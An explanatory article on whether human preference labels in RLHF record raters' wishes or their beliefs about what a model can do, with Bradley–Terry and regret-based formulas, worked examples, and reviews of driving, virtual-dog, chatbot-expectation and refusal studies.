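# Do human feedback labels express what raters wish for or what they think a model can do?

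## What does a human feedback label record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' responses. A rater (some papers say annotator or labeler) reads a prompt and two responses from a model, and marks one as better. The recorded judgment is called a label. Developers collect thousands of labels, train a second model to predict them, and then train the first model to write responses that the second one scores highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models without such training, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

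Developers usually treat a label as a record of what the rater prefers. A rater who marks the more modest of two responses may like it more. She may instead wish for the ambitious one but doubt that the model can deliver it, hope to push the training in some direction, or have no real view. The training receives only the label, which is the same in each case.

### From a choice to a trained model

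*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) discusses a real label from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the president of South Africa was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer. A reward model trained on this comparison gets the prompt, the two answers and the choice. The label doesn't record whether the rater cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

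Developers collect human feedback labels in the second of three training stages. In the first, they take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the second, this model writes several responses to each prompt, raters compare them, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is often a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. In the third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the model chooses its response, to raise the expected score. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because the reward model is only an approximation and a policy that moves too far tends to exploit its errors. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy on the comparisons without a separate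 reward model but relies on the same assumptions about raters.

Companies repeat this loop. Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that labels are most useful when raters compare responses from the current model or a closely related one. So raters see responses from one version of a model, while their labels shape the next version. Any opinion they form about the model's abilities may be out of date by the time training ends.

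Interfaces also differ in how they present the question. Some offer a plain choice, others offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie. Lambert notes that developers reduced those eight points to a binary signal when they trained the reward model, which discarded how strongly the rater felt. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the one beside it, so both may be wrong.

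### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a rater picks A is then the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a four-point lead about 98%. Developers pick the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding a hundred to every score doesn't change the predictions.

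Fitting this formula to labels requires strong assumptions about raters. Each response must have one score, which sums up accuracy, tone, length and everything else the rater cares about. The odds of choosing one response over the other must depend only on the gap between their scores, so their order on the screen can have no influence. The basic formula also assumes that all raters share one set of scores, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between raters can bias the result. A common fix is to multiply the gap by a number for each rater, often written β and called "rationality". Raters with a high β follow the scores closely, and their choices become almost random as β approaches zero.

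In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert traces the single score to a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They showed that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, since raters' preferences change over time, depend on framing, and can be circular when the responses are complex.

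The algebra also doesn't determine what r measures, and better-behaved raters would not change that. Raters might score responses by how much they would like to receive them or by how well they expect this particular model to execute them. The formula would recover either set of scores and fit equally well, so calling r a "preference" is an interpretation made by the people who use the formula.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind treating labels as preferences: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many raters' labels recovers the true signal. They consider this a reasonable approximation when raters agree on what they are judging, already hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response plausibly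 meet these conditions. The approximation becomes less reliable when the material is value-laden or unfamiliar.

### Human labels in 2026

Developers now use human labels alongside AI feedback, in which a model compares responses, and rubrics, which are written criteria for judging a response. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one human comparison costs between one dollar and ten or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. But if many raters share the same low opinion of a model's abilities and adjust their choices to it, their labels will all be biased in the same direction, and collecting more of them will not average out the error.

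Large developers still ask people for feedback. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Anthropic also trains its models toward a written constitution, and it explained in January 2026 that Claude itself uses that document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for Gemini. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions user interactions, synthetic data and material from vendors and professionals, but has no separate entry for preference labels. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell how much of any leading model's training depends on human choices.

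Using a rubric does not necessarily remove the rater's influence either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the two main kinds of supervision where no automatic check of the answer exists, and it cites work that uses preference labels to train rubric-writing models. If raters marked ambitious answers down because they expected the model to botch them, a rubric learned from their labels could penalise ambition.

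### Five readings of one label

Suppose a shop owner asks a model to move ten years of customer records into a new database. Response A is a program that does the whole job. Response B is a list of steps for doing it by hand, with a check after each. A rater picks B.

On the usual reading, she currently wants B and would choose it even if the model could reliably deliver either response. Perhaps she likes to see what happens to the records at each step.

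Or she much prefers the program but doubts that this model can write such programs dependably, and one that fails halfway could scramble the records. Her label is then feasibility-adjusted, meaning that it favours the response she thinks the model can manage. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. The short road is better if the car can repeat the drive exactly and steer well afterwards. If it can't, it may go off the cliff after being trained on a label that favours the short road. They observe that standard RLHF models don't account for this reasoning, because those models tie the label to what happened in the clip the rater saw, or to what a perfect driver would do next. Weighing an outcome by its probability is about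 as old as decision theory. Lambert quotes the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, in his lecture on the need to consider "not only the good and evil in itself, but also the probability" of each.

A feasibility-adjusted choice is different from doubt about the response on the screen. If the rater spots or suspects a bug in this program, she is judging the program, not what the model is able to do. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a rater who can't run the code may guess whether it works from the model's general reputation.

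A strategic label is one she chooses for its effect on the trained model. Suppose she thinks the program is excellent and that the model can easily write it, but believes other raters reward ambitious answers too freely. She marks B to offset their effect on the average. Her label then goes against both her wish and her estimate of what the model can do, so strategic choice needs a separate category, even though the rater at the cliff road is also thinking about the car after training.

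She might instead pick B because she enjoys standing up for caution, whatever the developers do with her answer. Political scientists discuss this kind of expressive choice when they ask why people vote. Someone may also enjoy endorsing bold answers that she would never want used on her own records.

It's also possible that she has no settled view and chose B because she had to pick one and B was easier to read. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. She might well pick A if asked again next week.

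More than one of these readings can apply to the same rater in a single afternoon. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether labels stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. This should expose many of the labels that have no view behind them. But it would miss a rater with a consistently low opinion of the model, because she gives the same label every time, adjusted for what she thinks the model can do.

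### Two senses of "idealized"

The word "idealized" has two senses that apply to different questions, so it is ambiguous to call a rater's wish an "idealized preference" and contrast it with a compromise based on what a model can do.

Here, a rater's "wish" means what she would choose, with her present knowledge and tastes, if the model could reliably give her any response shown. This definition idealizes only the model. Philosophers more often idealize the person and ask what she would want if she were better informed and had thought it over, which is what "idealized preference" means here.

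What a rater wishes for can easily differ from what she would want on reflection. Our rater may wish for the program, then learn that the shop must be able to account for every change to its records, and on reflection want the step-by-step list even from a flawless model. The economist Albert Hirschman made a related point in 1984, which Lambert includes among the limits of utility theory. He argued that people have preferences about their own preferences, so a rater can wish for the flattering answer while also wishing that she didn't.

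An idealized rater with better information would also know more about the model. If she knew exactly how often its programs fail, her choice might move further from what she wishes for and toward a well-founded judgment of what the model can do. So the question of what she would choose has no definite answer until someone specifies whether she is choosing for the real model or for one that never fails.

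### One label with numbers attached

Put values on the shop owner's case. To the rater, a working program (A) is worth 10, the list of steps (B) is worth 6, and a failed attempt at the program is worth −5. She thinks the model succeeds at such programs with probability q. For simplicity, let B always come off. Then A is worth

10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5

and she leans toward B whenever this is less than 6, that is, whenever q is below 11/15, or about 0.73. If the Bradley–Terry formula takes these values as its scores, the chance that she picks A looks like this:

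| Her estimate of q | Value of A | Lead of A over B | Chance she picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.73 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | 3% |

Her wish is the same in every row. Her label changes from nearly always A to nearly always B only because her capability belief, her view of what the model can do, changes.

Changing the β parameter cannot reproduce the effect of her doubt about the model. If she were four times less consistent, with a β of 0.25, the 98% in the top row would drop to 73% and the 3% in the bottom row would rise to 29%. Lower consistency only moves the probabilities toward 50%, while her doubt reverses which response she favors, so a reward model fitted to her labels would learn a strong preference for B.

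Suppose a second rater has no doubts about the model but finds automatic programs unsettling, so a working one is worth 2.5 to her. B is worth 6, so the gap is −3.5 and she picks A about 3% of the time. On this pair of responses, a thousand labels from her would look just like a thousand from the first rater at q = 0.5.

The difference between the raters shows when the model improves. Suppose its programs now succeed nine times in ten, and both raters know this. The first rater now picks A 92% of the time, while the second has no reason to choose differently than before. A reward model fitted to the old labels still scores B 3.5 points above A for both raters.

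## How could a belief about the model's abilities change a label?

The shop owner's doubt was a single number, her estimate of how often the program would work. Researchers who study how people judge robots and game-playing systems have had to break such estimates into parts, because their raters usually watch a short clip of behaviour and must guess what would come next. Their formulas show where a belief about a system's abilities can affect a label.

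### States, actions and value

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains the terms state, action and reward using the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A state is the situation the system is in, such as the current image on the screen. An action is what the system does in that state, such as jumping over a skull. Each action brings a reward, a number for how good that step was, which in this game comes from the score. When people compare behaviour, the reward stands for how much the rater cares about each thing that happens, and developers can't observe it directly.

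The value of a state is the total reward to expect from there on. It depends on the policy, since a skilled player can expect more from the same screen than a beginner. The usual notation is V^π(s) for the value of state s under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) for the total to expect if the system first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage is the difference between them:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

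Suppose a system at a fork goes left three times in four. Going left leads to a total of 8 and going right to a total of 4, so the value of being at the fork is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Left then has an advantage of +1 and right −3. The optimal policy, marked with an asterisk, always takes the best action. Here it would go left every time, so V* is 8 and going right has an advantage of −4. No action can do better than the optimal policy, so the highest possible advantage over it is zero.

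### Four ways to score a clip

A clip runs from a first state s₀ through a series of actions to a last state s_T. The rater compares two clips, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between their scores into the probability that the rater prefers one to the other, as in the shop owner example. The models below differ in what the score measures.

The most common choice is the partial return, which adds up the rewards inside the clip:

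partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t)

On this model, nothing the rater expects to happen after the clip can affect the label, which leads to some strange predictions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost reward for bumping the wall, so a rater who went by partial return would favour the first.

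Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge clips by their regret, which measures how much the system gave up at each step compared with the best action open to it:

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

The rater favours the clip with less regret. Take a task where every step costs 1 until the system reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because each wrong step costs a point and then another point to undo. If actions have predictable results, most of the terms cancel and the formula becomes

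regret = V*(s₀) − [Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_T)]

Under the regret model, a rater counts what happened in the clip and adds the value of the place where it ended, assuming perfect behaviour from then on. She also has to recognise good behaviour, which Knox and colleagues concede is less likely when she lacks expertise. In their delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. This is good evidence that people consider what could happen after a clip ends, but weaker evidence that they expect perfection, since a rater who expected decent driving would often favour the same clips.

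Dandekar and colleagues drop the assumption of perfection. In their model, the system follows whatever policy the rater imagines it will follow once the clip is over. Write V^B for the value of a state under that imagined policy. When both clips start in the same state and actions have predictable results, the score comes to

belief-based score = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V^B(s_T)

If a rater thinks the system is flawless, her V^B equals V*, and she makes the same choices as a rater who minimises regret. Once she expects mistakes, the two models no longer predict the same choices.

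Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, allow the rater to be wrong about the world as well. They call their score the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

Here V is any estimate of what comes next, accurate or not. In the main example, a robot on a grid is supposed to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it heading for the left edge, and the other shows it taking a path with twice the penalty. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end may favour the second clip. Another, who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, favours the first. Both want the robot to reach the treasure, but if developers know the grid doesn't wrap around and read the second rater's label through the regret formula, they will conclude that she likes something on the left.

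Developers could misread a doubt about ability in the same way. If a rater keeps choosing routes that avoid a narrow bridge because she expects the robot to fall off, developers using a model that assumes perfect behaviour can explain her labels only as a dislike of bridges. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain axioms, developers who fit V alongside the reward can recover a rater's goal even if her beliefs are false. But V alone doesn't show why she gives the bridge a low value. She may think the robot is clumsy or the bridge is weak, and only the first is a belief about what the system can do.

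### A safe action and a risky one

Dandekar and colleagues use a small example to show how much the imagined policy matters. A system can take a safe action, which gives 0 and ends the task, or a risky one, which leads to +10 if the system then does well and −10 if it does badly. The rater sees only the first action in each case. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the system succeeds after the risky action. The risky clip is then worth

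10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is more than 0 only when p is above one half. At p = 0.6 the risky action leads by 2 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it an 88% chance of winning the comparison. At p = 0.4 it trails by 2 points and its chance falls to 12%. The rater's goals are the same in both cases, and so are the clips.

| Score | What the rater expects after the clip | Which action she favours |
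|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Nothing that matters to her choice | Neither, since both clips contain a reward of 0 |
| Regret | Perfect behaviour | Risky, with a regret of 0 against 10 for the safe action |
| Belief-based | The behaviour she imagines | Risky if p is above one half, otherwise safe |
| Bootstrapped return | Whatever she estimates, about the system or the world | Risky if her estimate is above 0, otherwise safe |

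The threshold is one half only because the gain and the loss are the same size. In general, if success is worth W, failure F and the safe option S, the rater switches at

p = (S − F) / (W − F)

The shop owner's numbers (10, −5 and 6) gave a threshold of 0.73 because the list of steps was already worth a lot to her. If success were worth 90, failure −10 and the safe option 0, a rater would choose the risky action whenever she put the probability of success, p, above 0.1. So a label favoring the risky action doesn't show that the rater trusts the system, since she may think it will probably fail and still find the attempt worthwhile.

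In an older version of the example, from 2022, Knox and colleagues made the risky action a coin toss between a prize and a loss of 10, and the clips showed the result. A rater who never errs and goes by partial return ranks a win above the safe action and a loss below it, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only at 11, so developers can't use her labels to work out which action the system should learn. A rater who goes by regret judges the decision and ignores the luck, so she ranks both risky clips above the safe one when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

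The chance p in Dandekar and colleagues' version depends on how well the system behaves, which training is supposed to improve, whereas the odds of a coin toss stay the same throughout training. A rater who answers for the current system could therefore use a different p from one who answers for the system she expects next month.

### Repeating the behaviour, and what follows it

A rater may doubt that a system could repeat the behaviour in a clip, or that it would cope with what comes afterwards. Both doubts apply to Dandekar and colleagues' cliff road example, because the car has to repeat its careful drive and then steer well on the road after that.

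In the belief-based formula, the rater's belief about the model affects only the last term, V^B, which is the value of the clip's final state under the policy she imagines. The formula adds up the rewards within the clip as she saw them. Suppose the drive along the cliff is worth 10, the long way round is worth 6, and both clips end at the destination with nothing left to do, so V^B is 0 for both. The formula then gives the cliff road a lead of 4 points and a 98% chance of being chosen, however badly the rater thinks the car drives. But if she thinks the car has an even chance of repeating the drive and otherwise crashes, and a crash is worth −20, then trying the cliff road is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 to her, so she would pick the long road.

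A score that covered both doubts would need another probability. Let q be her estimate that the system can repeat what it did in the clip, and F the worth of a failed attempt:

value of trying = q × [Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V^B(s_T)] + (1 − q) × F

The shop owner's calculation was of this kind, with nothing after the clip. When q is 1, only the belief-based score remains.

Two mild doubts about a system can together lead a rater to prefer the safe action, even if neither would alone. Suppose she thinks the system has a 0.7 chance of carrying out the risky action properly and, if it does, a 0.7 chance of handling what follows. Success gains 10 and any failure loses 10. With only one of these doubts, she would value the risky action at +4. With both, the chance of success falls to 0.49 and the value to −0.2, so she leans slightly toward the safe action. The driving clips in Dandekar and colleagues'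 study gave people reason for both doubts, so a cautious label there could come from either one.

Where the clip ends determines whether the formula accounts for a rater's doubt about the model's abilities. If the clip of the cliff road stops at the first bend, the rater's fear that the car will go over is about what happens after the clip, and the formula fully accounts for it. If the clip runs to the end of the road, the same fear becomes a doubt that the car could repeat the drive, and the formula misses it. The safe-or-risky example works because its clips stop after one action, before anything difficult has happened.

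When two clips end in the same place, the rater's estimates of what happens next are equal and don't affect the comparison, as Marklund and Van Roy point out. If the cliff road and the long road meet at the same junction, how she thinks the car will drive beyond it no longer matters. But she can still doubt that the car would reach the junction by the cliff road.

When a rater doubts that a language model can repeat a response, she is usually doubting its reliability. The model has normally just written the response, so it can produce one like it at least once. She may still wonder whether the response was luck, or whether the model would do as well with the next customer's database. She has more reason to doubt the model's ability if a stronger model or a person wrote the response.

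### Chat answers and long tasks

In most chat training, very little follows the clip that the rater judges. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain that the methods behind ChatGPT and Llama 2 treat each complete response as a single action. The model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the user doesn't step in until it has finished. Training counts only the reward for that response and gives no weight to later turns.

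If it does end there, the value of the final state is zero for both responses. Partial return, the belief-based score and bootstrapped return all reduce to the reward for the response. Regret reduces to a constant minus that reward, and the constant is the same for both responses because they answer the same prompt. All four models therefore predict the same label. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the differences between preference models effectively disappear in this setting.

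The formulas no longer include the imagined policy, but the rater may still have doubts about the model. Like the shop owner, she can mark down an ambitious answer because she thinks the model couldn't write such answers reliably, and none of the four scores has a term for that. So for one-shot answers, a belief about the model's abilities has to affect the label mainly through this doubt about reliability, which the belief-based formula leaves out.

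Real conversations often continue after the rated response. Suppose one response asks a clarifying question and the other guesses what the user meant. The question's value depends mostly on how well the model uses the reply, so a rater who expects the model to ignore the reply has good reason to prefer the guess. Knox and colleagues call the decision to ignore later turns in such conversations unexplained, but they suggest it could make sense if raters already take the future into account when they choose. The number that developers call a reward would then be closer to an advantage, and it would be right to pick the response with the highest number. But their argument uses the optimal advantage, so it assumes that raters expect excellent behaviour in the later turns.

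Long agent tasks bring the future back in. Imagine that a rater looks at two coding agents an hour into a job. The first has made a small repair worth 3 and stopped. The second has begun to rewrite the whole component and has broken several tests, which puts it at −2 so far. Finishing the rewrite would add 12, and abandoning it halfway would cost another 8. If p is the chance that the agent finishes, the rewrite is worth

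−2 + 12p − 8(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A rater who counts only the work so far picks the repair, while one who assumes the agent will behave perfectly from here on picks the rewrite, which she values at 10. A rater who uses the belief-based score picks the rewrite only if she thinks the agent's chance of finishing is above 0.65.

Comparing finished jobs would remove most of this guesswork about the future, leaving only the question of whether the agent could do the job again. But longer jobs are harder for a person to review in full, so raters may often have to judge unfinished work or excerpts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in the 2026 revision of their paper that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely built preferences over multi-turn interactions into training. Uncertainty about what the agent would do next may therefore affect future labels more than it has affected the chat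 labels collected so far.

### Grading against the system's usual performance

A rater's belief about a model's ability can also change a label by setting the standard she judges it against. A teacher may praise a weak student for work that would disappoint her from a strong one. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that people train machines the same way, and their study of people training a virtual dog supports this. They model a single rating as the advantage, A^π(s, a), which is how much better an action is than what the system would do on average under its current policy. The trainer estimates that policy from what she has watched the system do.

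A system might choose among three actions that lead to totals of 2, 5 and 8. While it nearly always takes the worst action, its usual performance is about 2, so the middle action gets a rating of +3. Once it has learned to take the best action, its usual performance is about 8, so the middle action gets −3, even though the trainer still wants the same thing. Praise also fades as a good action becomes routine, because the system's usual performance approaches that action's total. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that ratings of this kind average to zero over the system's own choices.

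A developer who read these ratings as fixed rewards would misunderstand them. Comparisons are safer. Suppose the rater compares actions a and b from the same state and grades each against the system's usual performance:

[Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)] − [Q^π(s, b) − V^π(s)] = Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(s, b)

The baseline V^π(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels when the rater compares them. The best and middle actions score +6 and +3 with the weak system, and 0 and −3 with the strong one. The gap is 3 points in both cases, so the rater picks the best action about 95% of the time whichever system she has in mind. Two chatbot responses to the same prompt also share a baseline, so a rater's low opinion of the chatbot can't make her favour the modest response merely by lowering the standard.

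But only the baseline cancels. Q^π still depends on what the system will do after the action, so a rater who expects it to handle the follow-up badly will mark down an action that needs one. Her doubt about whether the system could repeat the action does not cancel either.

The baseline also has to be the same for both responses. It may differ if developers collect single ratings and turn them into comparisons later. Suppose a rater gives the middle action +3 while the system is weak. A month later the system has improved, and she gives the best action 0 against the new standard. Developers who subtract one rating from the other will conclude that she prefers the middle action by 3 points, even though she would have chosen the best action if she had seen the two side by side.

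## Do raters adjust their choices to what they think a system can do?

In the belief-based formula, a rater's opinion of a system can change her label. Few experiments have tested whether people actually judge this way. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with driving clips, and MacGlashan and colleagues had earlier tested something similar with a virtual dog. Nobody appears to have varied what raters believe about a language model's abilities and then measured which responses they choose, so the evidence on chatbots is indirect.

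### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of participants a video of the car driving safely, a second group a video of it driving unsafely, and a control group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving clips. All the clips showed legal driving, so nobody could choose between two clips by rejecting one that showed illegal driving.

The final analysis included 138 of the 259 participants. A test across all three groups found a difference (p = 0.033). Follow-up tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, found a difference between those who had seen the safe car and those who had seen the unsafe one (p = 0.015). A gap that large would be unlikely if the videos had no effect.

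The gap was moderate. Dandekar and colleagues measured a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. If there were no ties, the person who had seen the safe car would be more willing to choose risky driving about 66 times in a hundred. The groups therefore overlapped a good deal.

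Neither video group differed significantly from the control group, but this may only reflect the small sample. If the control group fell midway between the two video groups, its gap from each would be half the gap between them, and detecting it would take about four times as many people. But the control group most resembles ordinary raters, who rarely get a video about the model's abilities. The study therefore leaves open how much ordinary raters' labels depend on what they believe the model can do, and whether they usually overestimate or underestimate it.

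A more serious concern is that Dandekar and colleagues analysed only the extremely confident answers. Dropping hesitant answers is a sensible way to reduce noise, but people rated their confidence after watching the video, so the video could have affected which answers were included.

Suppose everyone picks the risky clip in 5 pairs and the cautious clip in 10, whichever video they saw. Someone who watched the safe car is extremely confident about 3 of her risky picks and 3 of her cautious ones, so half of the answers the analysis counts are risky. Someone who watched the unsafe car is extremely confident about 2 risky picks and 6 cautious ones, so only a quarter are. The analysis would then show a gap between two people who made identical choices, though a reward model trained on all their choices would learn the same thing from each. Nothing suggests this happened, but ruling it out would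 require analyzing every answer.

The unsafe video might also have made people more cautious in general. Someone who has just watched a crash may want any car to drive more slowly, even one she trusts completely. Her label would then accurately report her wish, which the video had changed, if only for a while. Dandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to score what participants believed about the car. A check like this can show that a video changed people's opinion of the car, but not that the changed opinion caused the changed choices, because the same crash could also have made them more cautious. Showing another group a crash by an unrelated car would help separate the two explanations, since that video should make people more cautious without lowering their opinion of this particular car.

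The study is decent evidence that what people have seen a system do can affect which of two clips they prefer, but weaker evidence that this happens because they are estimating the system's ability.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

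After every step, the trainer moved a slider, coded from −50 to 50, whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Each dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, but on the third every dog took the detour. The ratings for the first step of the third trip therefore show how trainers judged the same action by dogs with different histories.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
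|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to praise the step if the dog had previously walked through the green, and to punish it otherwise. The bad dog's ratings differed significantly from each of the other two dogs' ratings (p < 0.01), but those two did not differ significantly from each other. The bad dog's mean rating was well below its median, so some trainers evidently punished it quite hard even for improving.

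Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. Trainers may be judging the learner against its recent performance, or they may just be getting tired. The dog study is stronger evidence because tiredness can't explain why the same step earned praise in one group and punishment in another. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) built on that study in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, with a learning method that treats feedback as a critique of current behaviour. Their agent learned tasks in the game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. This result is encouraging for the method, but it isn't a new test of how people rate.

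The advantage formula, which compares an action with the learner's usual performance, doesn't fit all of the dog results. A dog that always takes the detour is performing at its usual level when it takes it again, so its rating should be near zero, but it received the harshest average of the three. Perhaps its trainers had scolded it for the detour on two trips and were annoyed that it hadn't changed. The praise for the bad dog could also have been a reward for responding to correction. If so, the trainers were reacting partly to how well the dogs took instruction rather than to what they believed the dogs could do.

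The result doesn't carry over directly to comparisons either. A trainer who praises a poorly performing dog for taking a detour should still pick the shortest route when she sees both side by side, because she would judge them by the same standard. The experiment didn't offer trainers that choice, but it does show that people consider a learner's record when they judge a single step. This is a concern for developers who ask raters to score chatbot responses one at a time, since the same response might get a lower score once the model has improved. The driving study is a greater concern for developers who ask raters to choose between two responses.

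### What people expect of a chatbot

The closest experiment with language models is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), in which 162 people each did three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. Beforehand, a web page told them which model they would use. The researchers paired each of three real capability levels with each of three displayed levels, so the page was wrong for two-thirds of the people. For example, someone could be told they were using the strongest model when they were using the weakest. People's evaluations followed what the page had led them to expect more than how the model performed.

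So it doesn't take much to change how people judge a chatbot. But the effect was the opposite of the one in the dog study, where people praised the same action more when they expected less. We therefore can't predict from a rater's low opinion of a model alone whether her scores will be too generous or too harsh.

These impressions were also of a whole model. A low opinion of the model changes which response a rater prefers only if it counts more heavily against one response than the other, as the shop owner's doubt did against the program. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did not measure choices of that kind.

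A model's reputation can more easily influence a comparison when the two responses are labelled with different model names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) attached true and false model names to responses and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as judges. Under false names, Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from about 11% to 51%. These judges were models, and people may be less easily influenced by names. A name also mostly affects what a judge thinks of the response shown, which is different from doubting that the model could produce another like it. And raters often don't see names. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two responses, reveals the models' names only after the vote.

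Raters also bring their own opinions of AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested, and the accuracy of its early suggestions had no strong or lasting effect on them, possibly because they already held firm beliefs about such systems that a few examples could not change. Participants who liked AI less did more accurate work because they let fewer of its errors through, although over half of the participants hadn't taken the survey that measured attitudes toward AI. Firm prior beliefs are hard to reconcile with the web page's large effect, unless people find a model's name more informative than a few of its outputs. If the beliefs are firm, telling raters what the current model can do may not change their labels much.

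### Refusals and admissions of inability

Refusals in existing data seem like a good place to look for raters' judgments about what a model can do. If a rater thinks a model cannot know the answer to a question, admitting this may be the best response the model can give, and a rater who takes that into account should prefer the admission to a guess.

Raters rarely choose responses that admit an inability. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Ordinary responses won 36% of the time and otherwise lost or tied. Responses that declined because the model lacked the ability or the information won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When compared with an ordinary response, the two kinds of refusal won 13% and 4% of the time, respectively.

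Pasch suggests that people may accept a technical limit as unavoidable while resenting a moral judgment. This would fit the idea that raters make allowances for what a model can't do. But technical and moral refusals occur in response to different kinds of request, and the data don't measure what voters believed about the models.

The votes are also hard to interpret because, in a comparison, each response is evidence of what a model can do. If one model says it can't look up a train time and the other gives one, the rater has just seen a model apparently look it up. She may pick that response because she wants the train time or because she now thinks a model can provide it, and her vote would be the same either way. Even a rater who cares a great deal about feasibility would often vote against the response that says it can't.

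In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing people one response at a time. Each of their 599 participants read responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. Zero, two or four of the responses were refusals, depending on the participant's group. Half of the rest were true answers, and half were hallucinations, which are plausible but false. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. They were most satisfied with true answers, less with hallucinations, and least with refusals.

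A bare refusal scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were common. *Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, found something similar for safety refusals. In their study of 480 people, giving general information without actionable detail more than halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. Some of the penalty for refusing therefore depends on how the model refuses, and has little to do with what people think it could have done.

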